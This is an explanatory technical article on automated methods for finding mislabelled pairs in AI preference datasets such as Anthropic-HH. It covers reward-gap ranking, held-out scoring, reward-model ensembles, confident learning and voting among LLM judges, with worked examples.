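# Automated detection of mislabelled examples in preference datasets

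## What a wrong label in preference data is

Preference data consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, two responses to it and a label marking one of them as better. The response marked as better is called the chosen response, and the other is the rejected response. Developers train language models on thousands of these pairs so that the models produce answers people prefer. Some labels wrongly mark the worse response as better. Automated detection methods score every pair to find the labels most likely to be wrong, so that people need to re-read only a fraction of the dataset.

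Much of the research uses Anthropic-HH ("helpful and harmless"), a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company collected it. Crowdworkers held open-ended written conversations with a language model and chose between two possible replies at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest reply. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so their pick marks what training should discourage. Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which makes it harder to say that a given label is wrong.

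### From a label to a training signal

Developers can train on preference pairs in two ways. The older way is to fit a reward model, which scores a response's quality with a single number, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model towards high-scoring responses. The newer way, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the pairs. Both are based on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons.

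The reward gap of a pair is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap fixes how probable the recorded label is:

P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(reward gap) = 1 / (1 + e^(−reward gap))

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of −2 gives 12%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average over all pairs of

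reward-model loss = −log sigmoid(reward gap)

A pair with a gap of 2 adds 0.13 to this sum, and a pair with a gap of −2 adds 2.13. Even at a gap of 2, the formula gives a 12% probability that a judgement favours the weaker response, so it allows for some contrary labels.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model with a piece of algebra. Reinforcement learning from preferences seeks high reward with little drift from the model's starting point, and the best solution to that problem has a known form. In that solution, the reward of a response equals β × log(π / π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π is the probability that the trained model assigns to the response, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the price of drifting. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two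 rewards for the same prompt, so the prompt's term cancels. What remains is the policy margin:

policy margin = log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]

DPO loss = −log sigmoid(β × policy margin)

The policy margin measures how much more the training has raised the probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. This margin multiplied by β replaces the reward gap.

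A reversed label, which marks the worse response under the labelling guidelines as the better one, is especially damaging under these losses. Each pair's gradient is weighted by sigmoid(−gap), or in DPO by sigmoid(−β × policy margin), so the weight grows with the model's disagreement with the label. A pair at a gap of −2 gets about seven times the weight of a pair at a gap of 2. This is useful when the label is correct, because training concentrates on what the model has not yet learned. But the better the model has learned the general pattern from the other pairs, the more strongly a reversed pair pushes it away from that pattern. Accordingly, the win rate of DPO-trained models falls as experimenters reverse more of the labels.

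### Four kinds of suspicious pair

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, define the cleaning of preference data broadly, as removing or correcting pairs that have a poor prompt, poor responses or an unreliable label. The definition is usable, but it groups together defects that need different remedies. The obvious correction is to swap the chosen and rejected responses, but this repairs only one of the four cases below.

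A label is reversed when the worse response is marked as chosen. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one, a user asks whom to call when locked out of a car. The chosen response recommends an app for getting a jump-start, which wouldn't unlock the car, while the rejected response suggests the manufacturer's emergency roadside assistance number. Swapping the two makes the pair a good training example, because the responses differ in quality and only the label was wrong.

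A near tie is a pair whose responses are so close that neither label is clearly wrong. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other says "sure" and asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Such pairs are common. When Min and colleagues had people re-read 100 randomly drawn pairs and allowed them to declare a tie, 18 ended as ties; in a second random hundred, from another part of the data, 8 did. The accurate label for a near tie would be a probability close to 50%. A label with two values cannot express that, so swapping it only replaces one arbitrary answer with another.

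Annotators can also differ because they value different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a prompt about what concepts a designer would put in a video game whose objective is to overthrow the US government. One response is a refusal and the other is an enthusiastic answer. Two careful annotators can choose differently, one because the request looks unsafe and the other because it is plainly about fiction. Swapping the label would overrule one of them without any evidence that they made a mistake.

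The remaining case is the defective pair, which no label can turn into a good example. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a conversation in Anthropic-HH in which a user plans to rob a neighbour's house and asks whether to go late at night. Both responses help with the plan. The original annotators had no "both are bad" option, so they had to choose one of the two. Swapping the labels would still teach the model to prefer a response that helps with the robbery. Other pairs are defective because of the prompt, as when a user asks the model to guess the colour of their eyes.

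Real pairs can be hard to classify. In one pair that Yeh and colleagues list as a difference of criteria, a user wants a program that reads books aloud and mentions that most of the books are in epub format. The chosen response asks about budget and format, while the rejected one names some products and breaks off mid-sentence. Yeh and colleagues see a choice between precision and speed, but one could also object that the chosen response asks about the format when the user has already given it. Which reading is right depends on the guidelines, and if these let workers decide what "helpful" means, the line between a reversed label and a difference of values remains unclear.

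### Agreement between annotators, and why disagreement is not error

Annotators often disagree on preference labels, though they agree more than the 50% of the time expected from random choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that the labellers who produced the training data agreed 72.6% (± 1.5) of the time, and a separate group 77.3% (± 1.3). It also cites 73% (± 4) for researchers who compared summaries in earlier work, so expertise alone does not remove disagreement. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, and Wang and colleagues put the usual range at 60 to 70%.

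The evidence suggests that not every disagreement between annotators is a mistake, so these agreement figures don't directly give error rates. If every pair did have one right answer, and annotators erred independently and equally often, an agreement of 72.6% would mean that each annotator picked the wrong response about 16% of the time, and an agreement of 63% would mean about 25%.

Zhang and colleagues examined the datasets MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each). After setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They read samples of these disagreements by hand, and over 75% involved matters such as length, technical level or an ambiguous prompt. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements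 in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Mistakes in the responses, which one annotator may catch and another miss, played a part in 14% and 24% respectively.

Yeh and colleagues came to a similar result. Three members of their laboratory re-labelled 160 pairs from Anthropic-HH, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options, and noted their reasons. Mislabelling explained 2% of the pairs on which the three disagreed, different thresholds for the same criterion explained 37%, different criteria 29% and subjective questions 28%. The sample is small and the annotators were colleagues, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Reversed labels could still be common, because careful re-readers who see a plain mistake such as the jump-start answer agree with one another and contradict the original label. The disputed pairs are therefore mostly not the mislabelled ones, and a low agreement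 rate is a poor guide to how many pairs are mislabelled.

The design of the task also affects the labels. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared rating each response separately with ranking the two against each other, and found that the two methods can yield contradictory preferences for 60% of the data. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgements, reports that its research team and annotators at first disagreed about what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question, and about topics such as gun control and marijuana. It attributes the disagreement to overly simple criteria, and reports that agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. Those figures are for safety labels, not choices between two responses, but they show how much apparent error can come from unclear instructions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, lists error as one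 source of disagreement alongside ambiguous data, the formulation of the task, and the annotators' backgrounds and preferences.

The same figures show why relabelling everything is impractical. A second set of labels that agreed with the first 72.6% of the time would differ on about 274 pairs in every 1,000, and someone would have to settle each one. Collecting several opinions per pair multiplies the work. MultiPref used four annotators per pair and needed about 40,000 judgements for a dataset of modest size, and *BeaverTails* employed 70 crowdworkers full time. The same money would correct more labels if it were spent first on re-reading the pairs most likely to be wrong.

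### Flags, precision, recall and false positives

A flag is a detector's verdict that a pair's label is probably reversed. To judge a detector one needs pairs for which the truth is known, either because people have re-read them with care or because experimenters reversed some labels on purpose. Take an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs in which 200 labels are reversed. The proportion is not far-fetched, since the re-readers of Min and colleagues found 13 mislabelled pairs in one random hundred and 33 in the other. Suppose that a detector flags 160 pairs:

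| | Label reversed | Label correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 760 | 840 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged pairs whose labels are reversed, here 120 of 160, or 75%. Recall, which some papers call coverage or detection rate, is the share of all reversed labels that the detector flags, here 120 of 200, or 60%. The false positive rate, which some papers call swamping, is the share of correctly labelled pairs that the detector flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. Most detectors produce a score, and the user sets the threshold for flagging a pair. A laxer threshold flags more of the reversed labels but also more of the correct ones.

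A detector can have a low false positive rate and still have poor precision if few labels are reversed. If only 40 of the 1,000 labels were reversed, a detector with the same recall of 60% and the same false positive rate of 5% would flag 24 reversed labels and 48 correct ones. Its precision would drop from 75% to 33%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the share of reversed labels is also known.

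The table also has no category for near ties, whose labels are neither reversed nor correct. If 30 of the 40 false alarms above were near ties, counting them as false alarms would give a precision of 75%, and excluding them would give 92%.

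## Scores from a reward model trained on the same dataset

The simplest detectors need only the dataset. They train a reward model on it to learn the pattern in the labels, then look for labels that contradict the pattern in the others.

### Ranking pairs by reward gap

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on all the pairs, with the labels as they stand.
2. Score both responses of every pair with the trained model, and subtract to get the reward gap.
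3. Sort the pairs from the lowest gap to the highest.
4. Flag the pairs at the bottom, either all those below a fixed gap such as 0 or a fixed percentage of the dataset.

It may seem odd that a model trained on a wrong label can expose it. Take ten invented pairs that look alike to the model: in each, one response answers the question and the other evades it. Eight labels favour the answer and two favour the evasion. As long as the model cannot tell the ten pairs apart, it has to give the answer the same lead, g, in all of them. The total loss is then

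−8 log sigmoid(g) − 2 log sigmoid(−g)

which is lowest where sigmoid(g) = 0.8, so g = log 4, or about 1.39. The eight majority pairs have a reward gap of 1.39 and the two contrary pairs have a gap of −1.39. The contrary pairs end up at the bottom of the ranking even though the model trained on them.

In the same calculation, the lead shrinks to 0.41 with six labels against four and disappears with five against five, so the method stops working. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports this effect in trained reward models, whose predicted probabilities collapsed to about 0.5 for every example as the share of wrong labels approached 50%. Beyond 50%, the signs reverse and the detector flags the correct labels. Because the scores depend on the majority among similar pairs, even a dataset with only 10% reversed labels may contain some type of question on which the detector flags the correct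 labels and accepts the wrong ones.

Reward-gap ranking also requires choosing how many pairs to flag. Yeh and Li, who included it in their benchmark of cleaning methods, tried removing the 10, 20, 30 and 40% of pairs with the lowest gaps and reported whichever percentage gave the best final model. Removing those pairs raised the average reward on three of their four datasets. Flagging a fixed percentage produces flags even in a perfectly clean dataset, and it limits precision. If 10% of the labels are reversed and the detector flags 40% of the pairs, at most a quarter of the flags can be right. Flagging every pair with a negative gap avoids this limit, but it catches many near ties whose gap happens to fall just below zero.

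The gap is a difference, so it also does not show how good either response is. Two excellent answers can have the same gap as two terrible ones, so the ranking does not find pairs that are defective because both responses are bad. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) makes a similar objection to selecting training data by margin alone, and instead maps pairs by the quality of their responses and how much that quality varies.

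### Memorisation and held-out scores

The ten-pair example depended on the model being unable to tell the pairs apart. Real pairs differ in wording, and a large reward model can use incidental phrases to identify a single pair. It can then reduce its loss by giving each contrary pair its own positive gap. Training strongly favours this, because the loss gives the most weight to pairs whose labels the model contradicts. Once the model has memorised a reversed label, the gap agrees with the label and the detector misses the error.

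Reward models memorise their training data quickly. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes a collapse in reward-model performance on a second pass over the same data and attributes it to memorisation. Wang and colleagues found that nearly all of their reward model's predicted probabilities moved close to 0 or 1 after about 10,000 training steps with the original labels, but after only about 5,000 when they swapped the labels on the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps. The model apparently spent much of the longer run fitting labels that contradicted the rest.

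One remedy is to stop training early. *ChronoSelect* (2025) summarises the evidence for this, which comes from image classifiers and similar networks. These networks tend to learn simple patterns from the correctly labelled examples first and fit the wrong labels later. This led researchers to the "small-loss hypothesis", which holds that examples whose loss stays small during training are very probably labelled correctly.

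It is difficult to know when to stop training. Developers usually stop when accuracy on a separate validation set no longer rises, but the validation labels often contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, an ordinary reward model kept improving on the original validation labels until about step 4,500 and outscored the models trained with noise corrections. On validation labels from GPT-4, however, its accuracy fluctuated widely, and they concluded that it was overfitting to the noise. Developers who rely on a noisy validation set can therefore stop too late. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) proposes Label Wave, a method that chooses the stopping point from the training run itself.

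*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), however, reports that networks trained on arithmetic tasks memorised wrong labels faster than correct ones in the first epochs (passes over the data). A small network trained on images of handwritten digits did the same. The proposed explanation is that a wrong label can produce a larger gradient than a correct one, which is also true of the reward-model loss. Both experiments used full-batch training, where every update uses the whole dataset. Developers train reward models in smaller batches and start from a pretrained language model, so the result may not carry over. Still, it would be prudent to reverse some labels deliberately and watch how their score gaps develop before relying on an early stop.

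Held-out scoring is the more dependable remedy. It divides the dataset into, say, four parts, or folds, trains a reward model on three of them and scores the pairs in the fourth. Repeating this for each fold gives every pair a score from a model that wasn't trained on its label. This takes four training runs, each on 75% of the data. The smaller training sets probably do little harm on Anthropic-HH, where *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that 10 to 25% of the data was enough for over 95% of the final accuracy. SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgements, needed at least half.

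Related pairs have to stay in the same fold. If an annotator ranks four responses to one prompt, the ranking yields six pairs, and an error about one response can affect several of them. If these pairs are split across folds, the model learns the error from the training folds and then agrees with the same error in the fold it scores. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) went further in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* and kept all the pairs from one user on the same side of the split.

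To measure memorisation directly, they trained 25 reward models on random subsets of the data, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 models and left out for the other five. They then compared the average probability that each group gave to the recorded choice. A memorised reversed label should get a high probability from the 20 models trained on it and a low one from the other five. They ran the experiment on PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community (about 137,000). Most pairs got a high probability from both groups, and large differences were rare.

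A large difference was not a reliable sign of a bad label, though. The models memorised most where users expressed a strong preference, and those pairs should be the easiest to judge. In PRISM this may be partly because the training objective included preference strength, but the pattern also appeared in Community, where the objective did not include it. For detection, the held-out probability alone is better than the difference.

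Held-out scores penalise correct labels that are merely unusual. The responses in PRISM come from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to recognise the style of the more popular ones. Their predictions for unseen pairs were much worse when the user had preferred a response from an unpopular model. A detector would tend to flag such a label even if the unpopular model had given the better answer. In Community, the reward models did badly on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or their topics, but almost all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

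### Averaging several reward models

The gap from a single model also depends on chance factors in training, such as the order of the pairs. In January 2024, Wang and colleagues published a version of the detector that averages out these effects. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic-HH, each with the pairs in a different random order. (Yeh and Li used eight models with different random seeds and described this as the original configuration, but the original paper reports ten.) Each pair then has a mean gap and a standard deviation, which measures how much the gap varies between models.

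Here is an invented example with five models and two pairs:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Mean gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | −2.2 | −1.9 | −2.1 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0.14 |
| Pair B | 2.4 | −1.9 | 0.8 | −2.3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.87 |

All five models score the rejected response in pair A above the chosen one by about the same amount. The mean gap of −2 gives the recorded choice a probability of about 12%, so pair A is worth flagging. This probability is the models' estimate of how often an annotator would make that choice, not the chance that the label is correct, and the models may be wrong about the pair.

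The mean gap for pair B implies a probability of about 52% for the recorded choice, but the individual models' probabilities range from 9% to 92%. Pair B would have ranked as more suspicious than pair A using only model 4, and its label would have looked safe using only model 1. The average gives no reason to flag it. The pair could be a near tie or concern a subject with few examples in the dataset, and someone would have to read it to find out.

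In the real data, about 25% of the training pairs had a mean gap below 0, and many others had a mean only slightly above 0. The standard deviation was stable in the middle of the ranking and rose towards both ends, so it has to be judged relative to the mean. One pair that Wang and colleagues consider mislabelled, about how to study efficiently for a test, had a mean of −5.86 and a standard deviation of 0.75. The near tie about running routines had a standard deviation of only 0.22, but that is about 80 times its mean of 0.0027. At the other end, a pair whose chosen response refuses to give out a singer's home address had a mean of 9.16 and a standard deviation of 0.99.

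To see whether the low gaps pointed to wrong labels, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs and compared the result with the original labels in groups of 500:

| Validation pairs | Agreement between GPT-4 and the original label |
|---|---|
| 500 with the lowest mean gaps | 16.4% |
| 500 with mean gaps near 0 | 54.4% |
| 500 with the highest mean gaps | 95.6% |

This is good evidence that the ranking is informative, since GPT-4 contradicted about five in six labels at the bottom. But that figure applies only to the extreme end, not to all pairs below 0, because agreement rises to about half as the gap approaches zero. The test also used validation pairs, which the reward models had not trained on. Developers want to clean the training pairs, and those were scored by models that had trained on them. GPT-4 also makes mistakes, and it may share some preferences with the reward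 models.

Wang and colleagues then divided the training set into ten slices by mean gap and trained a new reward model on each slice alone. The two lowest slices produced models with validation accuracy below 50%, worse than guessing. The next two reached about 50%. The other six produced clearly useful models, although the highest slice did not produce the best one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to surface patterns, because the training loss on that slice fell quickly towards zero while the validation loss rose.

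They interpret the slices as incorrect, ambiguous and normal data. However, the experiment is arguably partly circular. The lowest slices contain the pairs that contradict the general pattern of the dataset, so a model trained on them alone will learn the opposite pattern and score below 50% on the validation set, which follows the general one. This would happen whether the labels were mistakes or the consistent preferences of a minority. The comparison with GPT-4 is therefore the stronger evidence for actual errors, because GPT-4 did not learn its preferences from these labels alone.

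Averaging also does not correct for memorisation. All ten models trained on every pair, and if all ten memorised a reversed label, its mean gap is positive and stays positive however many models are added. Averaging can, however, be combined with held-out scoring. In a design like that of Verhoeven and colleagues, which requires 25 training runs, each pair's score is the average gap from five models that were not trained on it.

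### Confident learning

Reward-gap ranking leaves the cut to the user. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed a general method for classification datasets that derives a cut from the data. It works as follows:

1. Compute for every example the probability of each class, using models that did not train on that example. Northcutt and colleagues use four folds. As *Making Binary Classification from Multiple Unlabeled Datasets Almost Free of Supervision* (2023) notes, the probabilities would otherwise be over-confident.
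2. Set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the examples that carry its label.
3. Go through the examples again. If the probability of some class reaches that class's threshold, count the example as truly belonging there. If several classes qualify, take the most probable one, and if none does, leave the example out.
4. Treat the examples whose counted class differs from their label as likely errors.

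In an example by Northcutt and colleagues, a picture of a dog is labelled "fox", and the thresholds are 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for foxes. The method identifies the error if the predicted probability is at least 0.8 for "dog" and below 0.6 for "fox". Separate thresholds are useful because classifiers are often more confident about some classes than others. A class with inflated probabilities gets a higher threshold to compensate.

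Preference pairs have no classes like "dog" and "fox", so to apply the method one has to put the two responses in some order and label each pair "first is better" or "second is better". The order should be random, because if the chosen response always came first, every pair would have the same label.

Let q = sigmoid(reward gap) be the held-out probability of the recorded choice. A reward model scores each response separately, so q does not depend on which response comes first. The threshold for "first is better" is the average q of the pairs with that label, and the threshold for "second is better" is the average q of the remaining pairs. A coin toss decided the order, so each group is a random half of the dataset. Both averages therefore estimate the same number, t, and with 100,000 pairs they will typically differ by a few thousandths at most.

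The two thresholds have become one. A pair counts as a likely error when the probability of the opposite label, 1 − q, is at least t:

q ≤ 1 − t, or equivalently reward gap ≤ −log(t / (1 − t))

If the average is t = 0.7, for instance, the method flags pairs whose recorded choice has a probability of 30% or less, which means a reward gap of −0.85 or lower. Pairs between 30% and 70% count neither as correct nor as errors. This is a sensible way to treat near ties, though moving the cutoff would achieve the same thing.

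The other variants that Northcutt and colleagues tested produce the same ranking for preference pairs. Their baseline flags every example whose most probable class differs from its label, which for pairs means a threshold at a gap of 0. Other variants estimate the total number of errors from the counts, then select that many examples, either those with the lowest q or those where the opposite label leads by the widest margin. With two classes, this margin is 1 − 2q, so both methods give the same order. Confident learning on preference pairs therefore ranks them by reward gap, using held-out scores, and chooses the threshold automatically.

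The quality of the automatic cut depends on assumptions. Northcutt and colleagues prove that their method finds all the wrong labels and no others under certain conditions, one of which is that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, not on the individual example. With randomly ordered pairs, this would mean annotators confuse two nearly identical answers no more often than an excellent and a useless one, which is clearly false. Wang and colleagues tried traditional methods for noisy labels and for this reason considered them poorly suited to preference modelling.

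Results on other data suggest that the cut is too strict. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares confident learning with a full review of the labels on 40,000 scanned document pages. With its default settings, the method found less than a quarter of the wrong labels and underestimated their number by a factor of two to six. Simply flagging every page whose predicted category differed from its label found 23.5 to 38.4% of the wrong labels, depending on the model, with a precision of 38.3 to 53.3%. Classifying documents differs from judging preferences, and the review counted uncertain labels as wrong, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to preference data. But a threshold derived from average confidence doesn't guarantee high recall. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) treats the flags from confident learning as candidates for human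 review, which seems right.

In *Use Cleanlab to Improve LLMs*, Mauck and Mueller (2023) made an early attempt to find errors in Anthropic's preference data with Cleanlab Studio, a commercial tool from the company Cleanlab, which shares its name with the open-source package for confident learning. In one of the two pairs they show, the user asks how to make a piñata. The rejected response explains how, while the chosen one only describes what a piñata is. They report finding many more pairs of this kind, but they don't give the number of flags or the share that were right, or explain how the tool scored the pairs. The post, a vendor's demonstration, shows that software could find some plain errors in this dataset in April 2023, but it gives no basis for estimating precision or recall.

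### Scores collected during training

If a model learns the general pattern before it memorises the exceptions, its early predictions contain information that its final predictions lack. Some detectors therefore record each example's score throughout training. One of these uses the area under the margin, which Pleiss and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) defines it as the average, over all epochs, of the margin, which is the model's raw score for the recorded class minus its highest raw score for any other class.

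A preference pair has two classes, whose raw scores are the rewards of the two responses. The margin is therefore the reward of the response labelled as preferred minus the reward of the other, and the area under the margin is the average of this gap over training. Suppose a reversed pair has gaps of −1.5, −1.8, −0.6, 0.7 and 1.7 at five successive checkpoints. The final model has memorised the label, so ranking by the final gap would miss the pair, but its average gap of −0.3 is low enough to stand out. A correct but difficult pair with gaps of −0.4, 0.3, 0.9, 1.6 and 2.1 has an average of 0.9. The method needs only one training run, so it takes much less compute than an ensemble. However, the checkpoints all share any chance effects of that run.

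Developers often train reward models for a single epoch, as Cohere did in the first stage of its training, so one would have to save several checkpoints within the epoch and score the dataset with each. Alternatively, one can record each pair's gap just before the model updates on it. This requires no extra computation and gives a held-out score, provided that no related pairs came earlier, but the first pairs get their scores from a model that has hardly learned anything.

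Dataset cartography (Swayamdipta et al., 2020) measures the average probability that a model assigns to the recorded label over the training epochs, and how much this probability varies. Examples with a steadily high probability are "easy to learn", those with a steadily low one are "hard to learn", and those with strong fluctuations are "ambiguous". Reversed labels should appear among the hard examples and near ties among the ambiguous ones.

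Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, tested a version of this on preference data. Over several epochs, they recorded the mean and variance of each pair's loss and the accuracy of the predictions. Most pairs had a low loss and were labelled "robust". Pairs with a high loss and low accuracy were "non-robust", and pairs with a strongly varying loss and nearly random predictions were "ambiguous". They read some of the ambiguous pairs and found several whose two responses people also have difficulty telling apart.

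They then trained reward models on subsets of each group and on the full dataset, and used each reward model to train a language model. The table below shows how often the resulting language models won and lost in comparisons of their responses; the rest were ties.

| Reward model trained on | Helpfulness: won / lost | Harmlessness: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Robust pairs | 40.7% / 21.6% | 64.3% / 17.7% |
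| Full dataset | 32.0% / 25.0% | 40.3% / 20.7% |
| Non-robust pairs | 20.3% / 30.0% | 34.0% / 20.0% |
| Ambiguous pairs | 25.3% / 47.4% | 23.3% / 18.0% |

The robust pairs gave better results than the full dataset, so the groups differ in their value for training. The result is less convincing as a test of error detection. If most of the non-robust pairs had reversed labels, the reward model would have learned to prefer worse responses, and the language model trained with it should have lost far more often than it won. Instead, it won more often than it lost on harmlessness, and it did less badly on helpfulness than the model based on ambiguous pairs. A likely explanation is that the non-robust group, which has high loss, mixes reversed labels with correct labels that are hard to learn. Zhang, Jing and colleagues did not count how many labels in the group were wrong.

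They do provide evidence on a related danger, which arises when a reward model selects its own training data as it learns. A model that keeps only the pairs with a low loss keeps those that agree with its existing mistakes, and training on them reinforces those mistakes. Their solution is to train two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model picks the pairs with the lowest loss for the other to train on. Both models also go through the pairs from easy to hard, so that neither falls far behind the other.

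With 40% of the labels in Anthropic's data reversed at random, having two reward models filter each other's batches raised accuracy on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, from 64.4% for ordinary training to 74.4%. Among the variants without some of the method's components, the one in which a single model filtered its own batches did worst, with 67.6% at the same level of noise. The two models can correct each other only where their mistakes differ. Because they train on the same dataset, both will learn the same error if most of its labels for some kind of prompt are wrong.

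## Votes from outside reward models and language-model judges

An outside judge can be an LLM judge, which is a general language model prompted to assess responses, or a public reward model that another group trained on other preference data. In principle, an outside judge did not learn its preferences from the labels it checks, so it can contradict them even where they are consistently wrong. However, its standard of a good answer may differ from the guidelines the annotators followed.

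### Prompting an LLM judge

The judge is given the prompt and both responses but not the label. If it ranks the rejected response higher, the detector flags the pair. This requires no training and no access to the judge's weights, so it works with commercial models.

The wording of the judge's prompt matters. Yeh and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, both responses together and asked it to rate their "harmlessness, helpfulness, and level of detail" and give each an overall score from 1 to 10. The model had to write both scores before explaining them. Because language models write in order, the explanation could only justify scores the model had already given. Asking for the reasons first would probably be better.

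A language-model judge can also score each response in a separate prompt. This avoids order effects, and the scores distinguish two excellent responses from two terrible ones, which a direct comparison does not. But whole-number scores produce many ties, and the judge may miss a difference that would be obvious side by side.

Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, built preference data for grammatical correction by having a judge directly compare two corrections of the same sentence. Their prompt forbade ties and told the judge to pick whichever correction was "even marginally better". That suits producing training labels but is a poor choice for finding errors, because a judge that has to choose between tied responses in effect guesses, and would flag about half of them. Min and colleagues' two random samples of 100 pairs contained 18 and 8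 ties, so such a judge would flag about nine and four pairs whose labels were not reversed.

LLM judges also tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt. Suppose a judge would give the chosen response 7 and the rejected one 6, but adds 2 points to whichever comes first. With the chosen response first, the scores are 9 and 6. With the rejected response first, the chosen response gets 7 and the rejected one 8, so the detector flags a correct label. Averaging the scores from both orders gives 8 and 7, which cancels the bias. If the judge picks the better response instead of scoring each one, and picks whichever comes first in both orders, the pair should count as undecided.

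When Yeh and Li used GPT-4o to clean data, they showed it each pair once, with the two responses in random order. Randomising the order keeps position bias from systematically favouring chosen or rejected responses across the dataset, but the bias still distorts verdicts on individual pairs. They did use both orders when GPT-4o compared their finished models. Repeating the query in the other order only for flagged pairs takes fewer queries than judging every pair in both orders. This removes false flags caused by position bias, but it cannot recover reversed labels that the bias hid in the first query.

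Repeated queries also help with near ties. Yeh and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4's choices between two subtly different responses can split about evenly over several trials. A verdict that changes between trials is a reason to leave the label unchanged.

Finally, the judge needs the labelling guidelines, because they determine whether a label is reversed. The GPT-4o prompt above combines helpfulness and harmlessness, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers judged one or the other. A judge with that prompt may disagree with a correct helpfulness label because the chosen response helps with something dubious. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to curate preference data for reward models, gave its LLM judges the guidelines it had written for human annotators and up to eight labelled example pairs.

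### Majority and unanimous votes

A public reward model can vote on a label in the same way. It scores both responses, and a negative reward gap is a vote against the label. Several such models can form a committee, but their scores are on different scales, so the model with the largest numbers would dominate an average of the gaps. Counting votes avoids this, although a gap of −0.01 then counts as much as a gap of −5.

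Yeh and Li tested two rules with a committee of six models. The majority rule flags a pair if at least four models vote against its label, and the unanimous rule requires all six. Like a stricter threshold, the unanimous rule usually increases precision and lowers recall.

How much voting raises precision depends on whether the judges err independently. Take the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs with 200 reversed labels, and three judges who each contradict 80% of the reversed labels and 20% of the correct ones. If they err independently, the probability that at least two of them contradict a reversed label is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, and the probability that all three do is 0.8³ = 0.512. For a correct label, these probabilities are 0.104 and 0.008.

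Now suppose the judges react to the same surface features on a random half of the pairs and give identical verdicts there, while they err independently on the other half. Each judge alone is exactly as good as before:

| Rule | Recall, independent mistakes | Precision, independent mistakes | Recall, half shared | Precision, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
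| Majority of three | 90% | 68% | 85% | 58% |
| All three | 51% | 94% | 66% | 61% |

The unanimous rule's flags are nearly always right when the judges make mistakes independently, but about four in ten are false when the judges share some of their mistakes. If the judges always agreed, both rules would give the same result as a single judge.

Real judges are closer to the right-hand side of the table. Ryu and colleagues compared GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 with human preferences on SEEDA, a benchmark for grammatical correction. The three models matched the human preference in 76.0%, 80.5% and 75.5% of cases, respectively. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 87% of the time and unanimous verdicts about 98% of the time. In fact, the majority was right 79.0% of the time, slightly less often than Claude Haiku alone, and unanimous verdicts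 were right 83.1% of the time.

Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of votes. For k judges whose mistakes have an average correlation of ρ, it is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 between the judges on a panel of nine, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their mistakes were independent. The judges assigned labels such as "contradiction" rather than comparing responses, and about half of these shared errors came from overusing that label.

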